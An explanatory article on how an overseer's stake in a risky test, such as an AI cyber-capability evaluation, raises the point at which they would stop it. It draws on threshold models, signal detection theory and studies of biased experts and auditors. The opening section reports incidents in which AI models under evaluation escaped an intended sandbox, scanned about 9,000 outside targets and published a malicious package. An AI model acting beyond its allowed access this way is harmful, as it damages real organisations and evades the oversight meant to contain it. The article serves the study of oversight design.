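# Conflicts of interest in human oversight: when the person who can stop a risky test wants it to go ahead

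## What is a conflict of interest in human oversight?

In human oversight, a person watches an automated system or a risky test and can step in if something goes wrong. Companies and regulators rely on it for self-driving cars, medical software, welfare decisions and testing AI models, usually because nobody can rule out every failure in advance. It depends on the person being willing to step in. A conflict of interest arises when that person or their employer would lose something if they did.

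Suppose an engineer at an AI company starts a dangerous-capability test on Wednesday. This is an experiment to find out whether a new model can do something harmful, in this case break into computer networks. The model works inside a sealed-off practice network, and the engineer can press a button to end the run. The company needs the result by Friday, when it wants to decide whether to release the model. On Thursday afternoon, the engineer sees in the logs that the model is contacting an address they don't recognise. The address may be part of the practice network, but to find out, the engineer would have to stop the run and start again, which would delay the result until Monday.

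The engineer is fictional, but real tests of this kind have gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. By September Anthropic had counted a fourth incident. Neither the company nor its testing partner noticed at the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The company has since added a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the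 task and alerts a human.

### The terms

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a *human in the loop* as an individual who takes part in one decision alongside an algorithm. Some writers would put the engineer "on" the loop, because the engineer watches a process that can run without them, but this definition covers both positions. It also doesn't require the human to be effective, so someone who approves every output without checking it still counts. We can therefore know that a system has a human in the loop and still know very little about whether anyone would stop it.

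A *fallback operator* is the person who has to step in when an automated system or a test goes wrong. A *go decision* is a decision to begin or continue a test. The engineer makes one on Wednesday by starting the run and another on Thursday by not pressing the stop button. *Stop authority* is the recognised power to halt a test without first getting someone else's agreement, so an engineer who has to phone a director before pressing the button doesn't have it.

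A *stake* is anything an overseer gains if the test continues or loses if it stops. The engineer could have several:

- Pay: a bonus depends on how many tests the engineer finishes this quarter.
- Career: a reputation for holding up releases would cost the engineer a promotion.
- Credit: a completed run would make a paper with the engineer's name on it.
- Curiosity: the engineer has wondered for months whether a model could do this, and is about to find out.
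- Loyalty: colleagues have given up weekends for this release, and the engineer doesn't want to let them down.
- Deadlines: the result is due on Friday, and a restart means Monday.

Ordinary performance measures can create career stakes that are easy to miss. Under the test in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an overseer has real authority only if overriding the system does not harm their career under a throughput metric, which counts how many cases a worker gets through.

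### Why the conflict comes before any misconduct

A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a person's stake could sway a judgement that ought to serve another purpose, whether or not it actually does so. Medicine uses much the same definition, which a committee of the US Institute of Medicine set out in 2009 in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or recognition, will unduly influence decisions about a primary interest, such as the welfare of patients. For the engineer, the primary interest is that the test harms nobody outside it, and the secondary interest is having the result by Friday.

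On this definition, the conflict began when the company gave one engineer both the power to stop the test and a deadline to meet. If the engineer is scrupulous and stops the test at the first odd line in the log, they have handled the conflict well, but the next engineer in the same role would still have it.

People who are told they have a conflict of interest often ask others to look at their record or to judge the decision itself. The committee gave reasons against relying on either. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a serious attempt would require an intrusive investigation. Research also suggests that a secondary interest can influence people without their knowing it, so even a sincere account of one's own motives may be wrong. Most of the people a decision affects can't judge it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. In the engineer's case, even if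 the strange address turns out to be harmless, that won't show that carrying on was sensible, because on Thursday nobody knew it was harmless. Many such decisions are close calls with respectable reasons on each side, so a stake in the outcome can change the decision without leaving any evidence that it did.

Under a definition this broad, nearly every working overseer has some conflict, if only because they want to keep their job. The committee accepted that most secondary interests are legitimate and even desirable, and that deciding when an influence becomes undue takes judgement in context. Saying that an overseer has a conflict therefore identifies a risk but not how large it is. The committee also noted that policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than other interests, not because it is necessarily more corrupting. A financial disclosure form would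 reveal the engineer's bonus but none of the other interests on the list.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer must meet four conditions to do this effectively, each to a degree that suits the setting.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't provide it, and neither does a right to object in a workplace that ignores objections. *Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough to tell that a risk is present and which action would avert it. *Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and then carry it out, which a severely sleep-deprived person may be unable to do. *Fitting intentions*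 are those that suit the role, namely to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others.

The engineer on Thursday has a working stop button, a log that shows something worth checking, and a clear head, so they meet the first three conditions. They may still fail the fourth because they want the run to finish. Sterz and colleagues list conflicting interests as one way to fail it, along with lack of motivation and, worse, ill intent.

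They also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. An engineer who lets the run continue for the sake of Friday is therefore responsible for the consequences, even though they were not an effective safeguard.

Their example of a *role conflict* is an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also make sure that an AI system treats applicants fairly. Suppose the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite extra applicants who look less suitable. The manager can do this, knows it is needed and has full control of their actions, but their hiring role gives them a reason not to. Of the factors that Sterz and colleagues list as helping or hindering oversight, role conflict is the only one they link to fitting intentions alone. They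 base this mapping on reasoning and say that parts of it need empirical research. It may be too simple, because if a stake can influence people without their noticing, it could also change what they see in the log and so damage their epistemic access.

### One person, two roles

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues adopt the same four conditions in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The hiring manager also appears in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the seminar. The framework separates a task layer, where people do the work with the AI system, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. It divides the oversight layer into real-time overseers, who can halt or override single outputs, systemic overseers, who watch the system's behaviour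 over many cases and can have it retrained, and compliance overseers, who enforce regulations and contracts.

One person can fill several of the roles in these layers. In the worked example on hiring, the manager uses the AI system's scores to decide whom to interview and answers to a group leader for finishing the task successfully and quickly. The same manager is the real-time overseer, who must judge whether the scores are fit to use for each applicant. Gaube and colleagues list the overseer's willingness to intervene, and the economic and reputational losses that intervening could bring, among the preconditions for intervention. They also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. They don't rule out the double role, and there is a case for it, because a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool every day is well placed to notice mistakes that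 an outsider with no stake might miss.

The hiring manager's two duties are both legitimate, so the clash between them could be described as a *conflict of obligation* rather than a conflict of interest. The Institute of Medicine committee used that term for a clash between two duties when neither plainly comes first. The difference shrinks when the employer rewards one duty and ignores the other. If the manager's annual review counts days to hire and nobody counts unfair rejections, the manager has a personal stake in speed.

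### Failures that look the same from outside

An overseer may fail to intervene without having a conflict of interest. *Automation bias*, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, produces the same inaction. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. This result can be explained without assuming that they had a stake in the outcome. To reduce automation bias, overseers can practise on cases where the system fails, or be required to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's.

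Fatigue and boredom mostly weaken self-control and epistemic access. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, for example, was reportedly watching a television show. Better job design helps, as do devices that keep people alert. Some baggage-screening systems unpredictably insert fictional threats into the X-ray images and immediately show screeners whether they caught each one. Such a device would do little to help the engineer, who has already seen the strange address.

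Lack of power is also different from a conflict of interest. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser in that position could have had excellent intentions and still changed nothing. Fixing this problem requires giving overseers the authority and time to intervene.

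A deadline can create time pressure and a conflict of interest at once. If a Friday deadline leaves the engineer too little time to read the log, a second reader might solve the problem. If the engineer would lose something by missing the deadline, they have a stake in going ahead, and the remedy is to change what they stand to lose or to give the stop decision to someone else.

The causes can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about its training environments (the practice tasks on which models learn) as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer. The reviewers may have been overloaded, since the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. They may have stopped trusting an imprecise detector, or wanted to keep training on schedule. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a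 warning and trying to make the detector more precise. Those steps would address the first two possible causes better than the third.

### Where the stake lies

Sometimes only the operator has a stake in the test going ahead. For example, an engineer may want to publish a paper on the results, while the company is willing to delay the test. This is the easiest case to fix, because the company can give the power to stop the test to a colleague who has no interest in the result.

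The employer who designs the operator's job can also have a conflict of interest. An engineer on a fixed salary may not care when the model ships, but the company does, and it decides how many runs the engineer watches at once, how much time each log gets and who has to approve a stop. The Polish managers did something similar when they blocked overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Replacing the operator wouldn't solve this problem, since the next one would have the same job.

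Often both the overseer and the employer have a stake, because the employer passes its own interest on through targets. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally required to review the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. The EDPS concludes that these staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system but lacked fitting intentions. That reading is plausible, though workers whom management had told to hurry may also have had less power than the rules suggested.

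Overseers may favour the company's interests even without targets. The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI support. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, including when those interests were only implicit. Several people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that human overseers' incentives in their own industry may favour business interests over ethical concerns.

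When the employer has a stake, choosing a more conscientious engineer is a weak remedy. The alternative is *structural independence*, which comes from how an organisation appoints, pays, informs and protects its overseers rather than from their character. For the engineer, it could mean a salary that doesn't depend on finished tests, direct access to the logs, and a manager outside the team that wants the release.

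## How does a stake in the test change the point at which a person stops it?

On Thursday afternoon, the engineer doesn't know whether the strange address is outside the practice network. They have to decide how likely that must be before they stop the test and give up Friday's result. This is their *intervention threshold*, the probability of harm above which an overseer stops the test. A short calculation gives the threshold for someone with no stake in the test and the amount a stake would move it.

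### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that the test is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous test continues, and C the cost of stopping a sound one, such as a rerun and a late result. On average, continuing costs p × H and stopping costs (1 − p) × C. A neutral overseer counts both in full, whoever bears them, and stops when continuing would cost more. That happens when

p / (1 − p) > C / H

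The left-hand side is the odds of harm. If C is 1 and H is 99, the threshold odds are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. A neutral overseer will therefore stop some tests that are very probably fine, because missing one danger is as bad as stopping 99 tests needlessly.

Doctors can use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a term to Pauker and Kassirer's classic version for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. A patient who dreads the treatment needs a higher probability of disease before accepting it. That patient will live with the result, but a risky test may harm people who have no say in how the overseer weighs that harm.

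Now give the engineer a stake. Stopping a sound test costs them a private loss b, perhaps a bonus, on top of the company's delay. If the model does break into someone's network, the victims are strangers, so the engineer feels only a share s of the harm. Their threshold odds become

(C + b) / (s × H)

With b = 4 and s = 1/3, the odds at the threshold are 5/33, so the threshold rises from 1% to about 13%. The bonus alone would raise it to about 5%, and the discounted harm alone to about 3%. The combined increase is larger because their effects on the odds multiply.

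Suppose the engineer puts the chance of danger at 10%. Continuing has an expected harm of 9.9 units and stopping has an expected loss of 0.9, yet the engineer continues. If they would lose the bonus for any stop, including a justified one, they would stop only once the chance of danger reached nearly 15%. And if the bonus mattered more to them than their share of the harm, no evidence would make them stop.

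Reducing what the company loses by stopping a test may not help much. If a better system cut that loss, C, from 1 to 0.1, the neutral threshold would drop to 0.1%, but the engineer's would fall only from 13% to 11%, because most of what the engineer loses by stopping is their own bonus.

We can also work backwards from the point at which a person acts to how they weigh the two possible errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, the engineer treats a missed danger as 6.6 times as bad as a needless stop, when the true figure is 99. The engineer could sincerely believe that they take safety seriously and still act on the lower figure.

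### Equal eyesight, different criteria

Overseers see warning signs rather than p itself, and have to decide how many are too many. *Signal detection theory* is a way to measure separately how well someone tells two things apart and where they draw the line between them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

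In a simple model, each test log gets a score for how alarming it looks. Sound tests sometimes produce strange lines and dangerous ones sometimes look normal, so their scores overlap. The model assumes that the scores for each kind of test form a bell curve, that both curves have the same spread, and that the average dangerous test scores two standard deviations higher than the average sound one. This distance is the overseer's *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), so here d′ = 2. The overseer stops every test that scores above a chosen threshold, called the *criterion*. Raising the criterion leads to fewer needless stops but more missed dangers, and no criterion can eliminate both errors as long as the curves overlap.

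The best place for the criterion depends on the costs and on how common danger is. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formula, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same rule to people checking AI-assisted work. For the engineer it takes three steps:

1. Multiply the odds that a test is sound by the threshold odds. The result, β, is how many times likelier the warning signs must be in a dangerous test than in a sound one.
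2. Take the natural logarithm of β.
3. Divide by d′. The answer is how far above the midpoint between the two curves the criterion should sit, in standard deviations.

Suppose that 1 test in 100 is dangerous. For the neutral overseer, β is 99 × 1/99 = 1, and its logarithm is 0, so the criterion is at the midpoint between the two curves. The midpoint is one standard deviation from the centre of each curve, and about 16% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the neutral overseer misses about 16% of dangerous tests and needlessly stops about 16% of sound ones.

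For the interested overseer, β is 99 × 5/33 = 15, which puts the criterion 1.35 standard deviations above the midpoint. They miss about 64% of dangerous tests and needlessly stop about 1% of sound ones. Over 10,000 tests, the two would compare like this:

| | Neutral overseer | Interested overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tests missed, out of 100 | 16 | 64 |
| Sound tests stopped, out of 9,900 | 1,571 | 92 |
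| Share of all decisions that were correct | 84% | 98% |
| Total cost of mistakes, in units of C | about 3,100 | about 6,400 |

Both overseers read the same logs and distinguish dangerous tests from safe ones equally well (they have the same d′), so the whole difference between them comes from where they put the criterion. Clearer logs would help both, but the interested overseer would still miss more dangerous tests. If d′ doubled to 4, the neutral overseer would miss about 2% of them and the interested one about 9%.

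Laboratory evidence supports this separation. Sengupta and Sridharan (2025), in *Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making*, asked 24 people to report whether a striped pattern had changed its tilt. In some sessions, a correct "yes" paid more than a correct "no", or the reverse. This moved people's criterion without reliably changing their sensitivity. In other sessions, every correct answer paid more on one side of the screen than on the other, which raised sensitivity on the better-paid side but left the criterion unchanged. So paying more for correct answers of either kind can increase attention, while paying more for one particular answer shifts the criterion. The separation wasn't perfect, since people discriminated somewhat better on the side where both answers always paid equally. The task also differs greatly from reading a test log, since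 the patterns appeared for only a fifth of a second.

### Why a biased record can look like skill

A manager who compared the two overseers on accuracy would promote the wrong one. The interested overseer is right 98% of the time, and more than a quarter of their stops are justified, compared with about 5% of the neutral overseer's. But someone who never stopped a test would be right 99% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, warns that a judge's accuracy can change because the judge has become better at telling cases apart or more suspicious, and that a single score doesn't show which.

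The manager also can't identify an interested overseer from the rate of needless stops alone. A neutral overseer with extraordinary sensitivity, a d′ of about 4.7, would also needlessly stop only 1% of sound tests, but would miss only 1% of dangerous ones. To tell the two apart, the manager would have to count misses, which are very rare. In a run of 100 tests, the interested overseer has a 53% chance of missing no dangerous tests. A miss may also cause no visible harm or go unnoticed, as Anthropic's real incidents did at first.

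*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a hidden shift of this kind. In the study, 290 people did word puzzles and judged whether a particular theme was present, either alone or with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who received the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was present. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge didn't affect how much evidence they needed. The shift came from the design of the AI tool, not from a stake in the result, and the participants were members of the public, so the study mainly shows that an accuracy score can hide a change in how much evidence people require.

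Repetition can also move the criterion when nobody has a stake. When the original experiment on rare targets cut their frequency from 50% of searches to 1%, the share that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but they were not reliably worse at telling whether one was present. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. The largest shifts came from small studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

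Some of this shift is rational, because the formula also gives a higher criterion when danger is rarer. But it makes the manager's job harder, because after a year of uneventful tests, an overseer who has slowly stopped expecting trouble could have the same record as one who wants the release to go ahead.

### Paying for accuracy, and planting test cases

If a bonus can raise the threshold for stopping a test, paying overseers to be right might lower it again, but this becomes expensive as the system under review gets safer. A reviewer whose AI system is nearly always right can skip the effort of checking and still be right nearly every time. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

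Suppose that checking an output properly takes the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches any error, and that the company pays the reviewer only for correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 1 time in 100, checking raises the reviewer's chance of payment by one percentage point, so it is worth doing only if a correct output pays at least $100. If the AI is wrong 1 time in 1,000, the payment must be at least $1,000, and the company would owe it for almost every output.

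Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this incentive collapse is general. When pay rises linearly with accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes may slow the growth, but under any rule based only on accuracy, the required pay rises without limit as errors become rarer. Random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers don't prevent this.

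Yin and colleagues propose planting *sentinel* tasks, in which the company deliberately makes the AI's output wrong, and paying reviewers a bonus for catching those errors. If 5% of outputs are sentinels and each catch pays $25, checking earns the reviewer an average of $1.25 per output, however reliable the AI has become. The company can create sentinels by altering the AI's outputs or reusing its past mistakes, as long as reviewers can't recognise them without doing the check. The evidence for the scheme consists of proofs and simulated effort, so it still needs a trial with real reviewers.

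Evidence on planted cases without the bonus is mixed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that scattering 50 known targets among 250 ordinary searches helped students find more of the real ones. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, and the students' decision criterion didn't change. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

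The engineer doesn't lack effort, which is the problem in incentive collapse, but planted dangers could still help. A bonus for catching them would offset the bonus for finishing, and the manager could count how many the engineer missed. Out of 25 planted dangers, the neutral overseer would miss about 4 and the one with a stake would miss about 16.

### Where the model falls short

People adjust their criterion in response to payoffs, but usually by less than the formula implies. Locke and Robinson describe an experiment in which correctly identifying a high tone paid four times as much as identifying a low one. The best criterion was 0.4 standard deviations below the midpoint, but healthy volunteers moved theirs by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports the same shortfall in every condition. If the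 interested overseer moved only a third as far as the formula implies, they would miss about 29% of dangerous tests, which is less than the 64% implied by the full shift but still nearly twice the neutral rate.

The model also assumes that everyone knows the size of the two harms and the base rate of dangerous runs. For a new kind of test, nobody knows whether H is 99 or 9,900, or whether 1 run in 100 is dangerous. Even in medicine, the ratio of the two harms is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients, as *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out. An overseer with a stake could settle on a convenient estimate without feeling dishonest. The model leaves this out. It also leaves out any effect of a stake on how people read the evidence, which experiments on biased judgement address.

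A stake can also make an overseer too quick to stop a test. Suppose an overseer fears being blamed for an accident, and so gives the harm three times its usual weight, but would lose nothing personally by stopping. Their threshold falls to about 0.3%. They miss only 6% of dangerous tests but needlessly stop a third of the sound ones. Their mistakes lead to losses of about 3,800 units over 10,000 tests, which is also more than the neutral overseer's.

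## Do people with a stake judge the same evidence differently?

So far, the neutral and the interested overseer have read the log the same way and differed only in when they would act. A stake could also change how people read the log. On Thursday afternoon, an engineer who wants the run to finish might think there is a 10% chance that the strange address lies outside the practice network, and knowingly accept that risk. Another engineer with the same deadline might remember that practice networks are full of odd addresses and sincerely put the chance at half a percent. The second engineer may have the same 1% threshold as a neutral overseer and let the run continue only because their estimate is lower.

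An engineer who gambles on a 10% chance of harm and one who believes the chance is half a percent would both let the run continue, so a manager can't use a record of stops to tell them apart. In the bell-curve model, reading every log as slightly less alarming has exactly the same effect as raising the criterion for stopping. But a rule to stop at 1% would restrain only the first engineer, because the second could follow it faithfully and still continue. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking for a private estimate and paying for accuracy, so that anyone who misreports their belief loses money.

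None of the studies below involved a person stopping a live dangerous test. In most of them, people worked through case files, company accounts or pictures, and nobody outside the experiment would suffer if they were wrong.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Some US states can keep sex offenders confined after their sentences end if they seem likely to offend again. Each side may hire an expert to score the offender on standard risk-assessment tools. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

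Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the researchers set up the deception. They offered experts free training in two scoring tools if they would come back a few weeks later for paid work. Each expert then spent 15 minutes with a real lawyer, who played a prosecutor for half of them and a defence lawyer for the rest. Each expert earned $400, whatever scores they gave. But the lawyer hinted at future work if the consultation went well, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a blog account of the paper.

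Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, if the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

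The gap was clearest on the PCL-R, a 40-point psychopathy checklist on which experts must judge traits such as superficial charm. On the three main files, prosecution experts' scores averaged about three points higher than defence experts' scores. Pacific Standard reports that the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of all possible prosecution-defence pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time. On the Static-99R, which leaves less room for judgement, RSOL Wisconsin reports a significant difference on only one of the four files.

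The researchers assigned the sides at random, so we can rule out that lawyers had picked experts who already agreed with them. Studies of real court cases can't rule this out, as *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out. In practice the two effects could add up, because a company that chooses its own overseer can choose someone relaxed about risk, who may then become more relaxed by working there.

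The experiment compared two partisan groups without a neutral one, so we can't tell whether the prosecution experts scored too high, the defence experts too low, or both. The lawyer told each group which side it was working for and also gave it a view of the cases, so loyalty, hopes of more work and suggestion could all have contributed to the difference. Experts on the same side also disagreed widely. On one file, prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and defence experts' from about 17 to 34.

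The scores also went to the client, so some experts may have skewed them on purpose. To find out whether people believe their own biased judgements, researchers need to give them a reason to be accurate.

### When people are paid to be accurate

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review experiments on this question in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of students played the two sides in a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. Both students read the same testimony. Before trying to negotiate a settlement, each privately predicted what the judge had awarded and earned a bonus for coming close. Students had no reason to exaggerate the strength of their case, because their opponent wouldn't see the prediction and a wrong one would lose them the bonus.

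The students playing the motorcyclist still predicted awards about $14,500 higher on average than those playing the driver. In a later version, half the pairs learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and the other half only afterwards. The gap between the two sides' predictions was about $18,500 when they knew their roles first and about $7,000 when they didn't. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Both sets of pairs had the same stake when they made their predictions, so much of the bias must have arisen while people were reading.

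The engineer who sincerely sees less risk is in a similar position. They know about Friday's deadline before they open the log and read every line with it in mind. The comparison has limits, since the students were arguing over money in a case with plausible points on both sides, and the bonus for accuracy was small.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked participants to value a company for either its buyer or its seller. Participants were meant to be independent, and they gave both a valuation to their client and a private judgement, for which they were rewarded for being objective. The private judgements were also biased in the client's favour, which suggests that participants had come to believe what they told the client.

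*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study that found a related tendency in professional auditors. The researchers gave 139 auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half the auditors imagined that the company under review had hired them, and half imagined that an outside firm dealing with the company had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average about 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules. They had no real client or fee to lose, so even an imagined client can shift an auditor's judgement. The study didn't measure how large the shift would be for an auditor who had worked for a client for ten years.

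### Why honesty and training may not help

*Motivated reasoning* is the tendency to search for and weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can believe what they want only if they can justify it in a way that would look reasonable to a neutral observer, and that wanting a particular answer affects which memories and rules of reasoning they use to build that justification.

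The engineer might see the strange address, worry about Friday, and look for an explanation. They recall a test last spring in which an address like this turned out to be harmless. That is a respectable reason, so they stop looking. If they had wanted the run to end, they might have kept going and recalled the test in which the connection really was open. They have not lied or broken a rule. They honestly report what they believe, but their wish to finish has already affected that belief.

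This is also why warning people about bias may achieve little. In another version of the lawsuit experiment, Babcock and Loewenstein's participants first read an explanation of self-serving bias. Reading it did not narrow the gap between the two sides' predictions, although it made people more inclined to expect bias from their opponent. Making participants list the weaknesses in their own case did reduce the gap.

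Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that the forensic experts, too, knew experts could favour the side that hired them but often had a "blind spot" about themselves. Pacific Standard adds that public employees thought private practitioners were the ones vulnerable to bias, and that older and younger experts suspected each other. All of them had recently had two days of training in the tools they were using. Such training teaches people how to score a case and may make scores more consistent, but it doesn't remove the reason to prefer a high or a low score.

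Knowingly accepting more risk is easier to deal with, at least in principle, than sincerely misreading the evidence. The engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of harm can say so if asked, and may be embarrassed to defend going ahead. A manager can also change the bonus or impose a fixed threshold. These measures work against sincere misreading only if they change what the engineer wants before they read the log, or bring in a reader who wants something else.

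### When the overseer made the original decision

The engineer has another stake, which isn't financial: they started the run. If they stop it on Thursday, they may have to admit that Wednesday's decision to start it was a mistake. *Escalation of commitment* is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it.

Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) with 240 business students, who each played a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive extra research money, while others learned that a previous executive had already chosen. They then saw several years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that then declined gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the chosen division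 about $8–9 million.

Prior confidence is unlikely to explain the whole difference. People who pick a division presumably think well of it, and may have good reasons to keep doing so, but students whose chosen division then did well didn't favour it to the same extent. Staw measured how people allocated money, not what they expected to happen, so we can't tell whether they thought the division would recover or simply hated to give up on it. The effect also isn't universal. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias: Does It Extend to Marketing?*, didn't find it when they gave people marketing decisions.

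Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput looked for the same pattern in real organisations in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997). They followed 132 California banks over nine years. Banks must eventually set money aside for bad loans and write them off, but managers have some discretion over when to admit that a loan has gone bad. Banks recognised more of their bad loans after senior executives left, as we would expect if those executives had been reluctant to give up on loans made under their leadership.

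Of these studies, this one comes closest to a decision to stop something, because the managers were making real choices with real money. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the executives who left were not chosen at random. New managers also have a stake of their own, since writing off bad loans early puts the blame on their predecessors and makes later results look better. A colleague who takes over the engineer's run on Thursday would not need to defend Wednesday's decision, but might enjoy finding fault with it.

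### People who oversee AI systems

The European Commission ran the best-known study of a conflict between fairness and an employer's interests in AI oversight, but the study shows less than summaries of it suggest. The European Data Protection Supervisor says the Commission's experiments found that participants preferred company interests over fairness, but this finding comes from follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants.

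Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. One group of professionals worked alone. Another saw recommendations from a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. A third saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

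The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, while the discriminatory system turned it into a preference for men and led people to choose fewer Italians. Human oversight therefore didn't filter out the discrimination, even though the participants knew about it.

Participants had money at stake, because their pay depended on how well their chosen applicant had performed. But every professional in a given sector had the same kind of stake, so the experiment doesn't show what difference it made. The money didn't obviously dominate their choices. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that most participants would have earned significantly more by always following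 the AI. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time.

The 13 interviewees, all volunteers from the experiment, saw it as their role to represent their employer's perspective and didn't express willingness to challenge its guidelines. Gaudeul and colleagues chose not to count how many people said what, so we don't know how many of the 13 shared this view. If their accounts are accurate, they would knowingly put the company first rather than fail to see the unfairness. But the experiment gives a reason to be cautious about these accounts, because participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they hadn't.

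A different experiment did vary what overseers gained. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the effort of checking, which also drives incentive collapse. In their model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) − effort / (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

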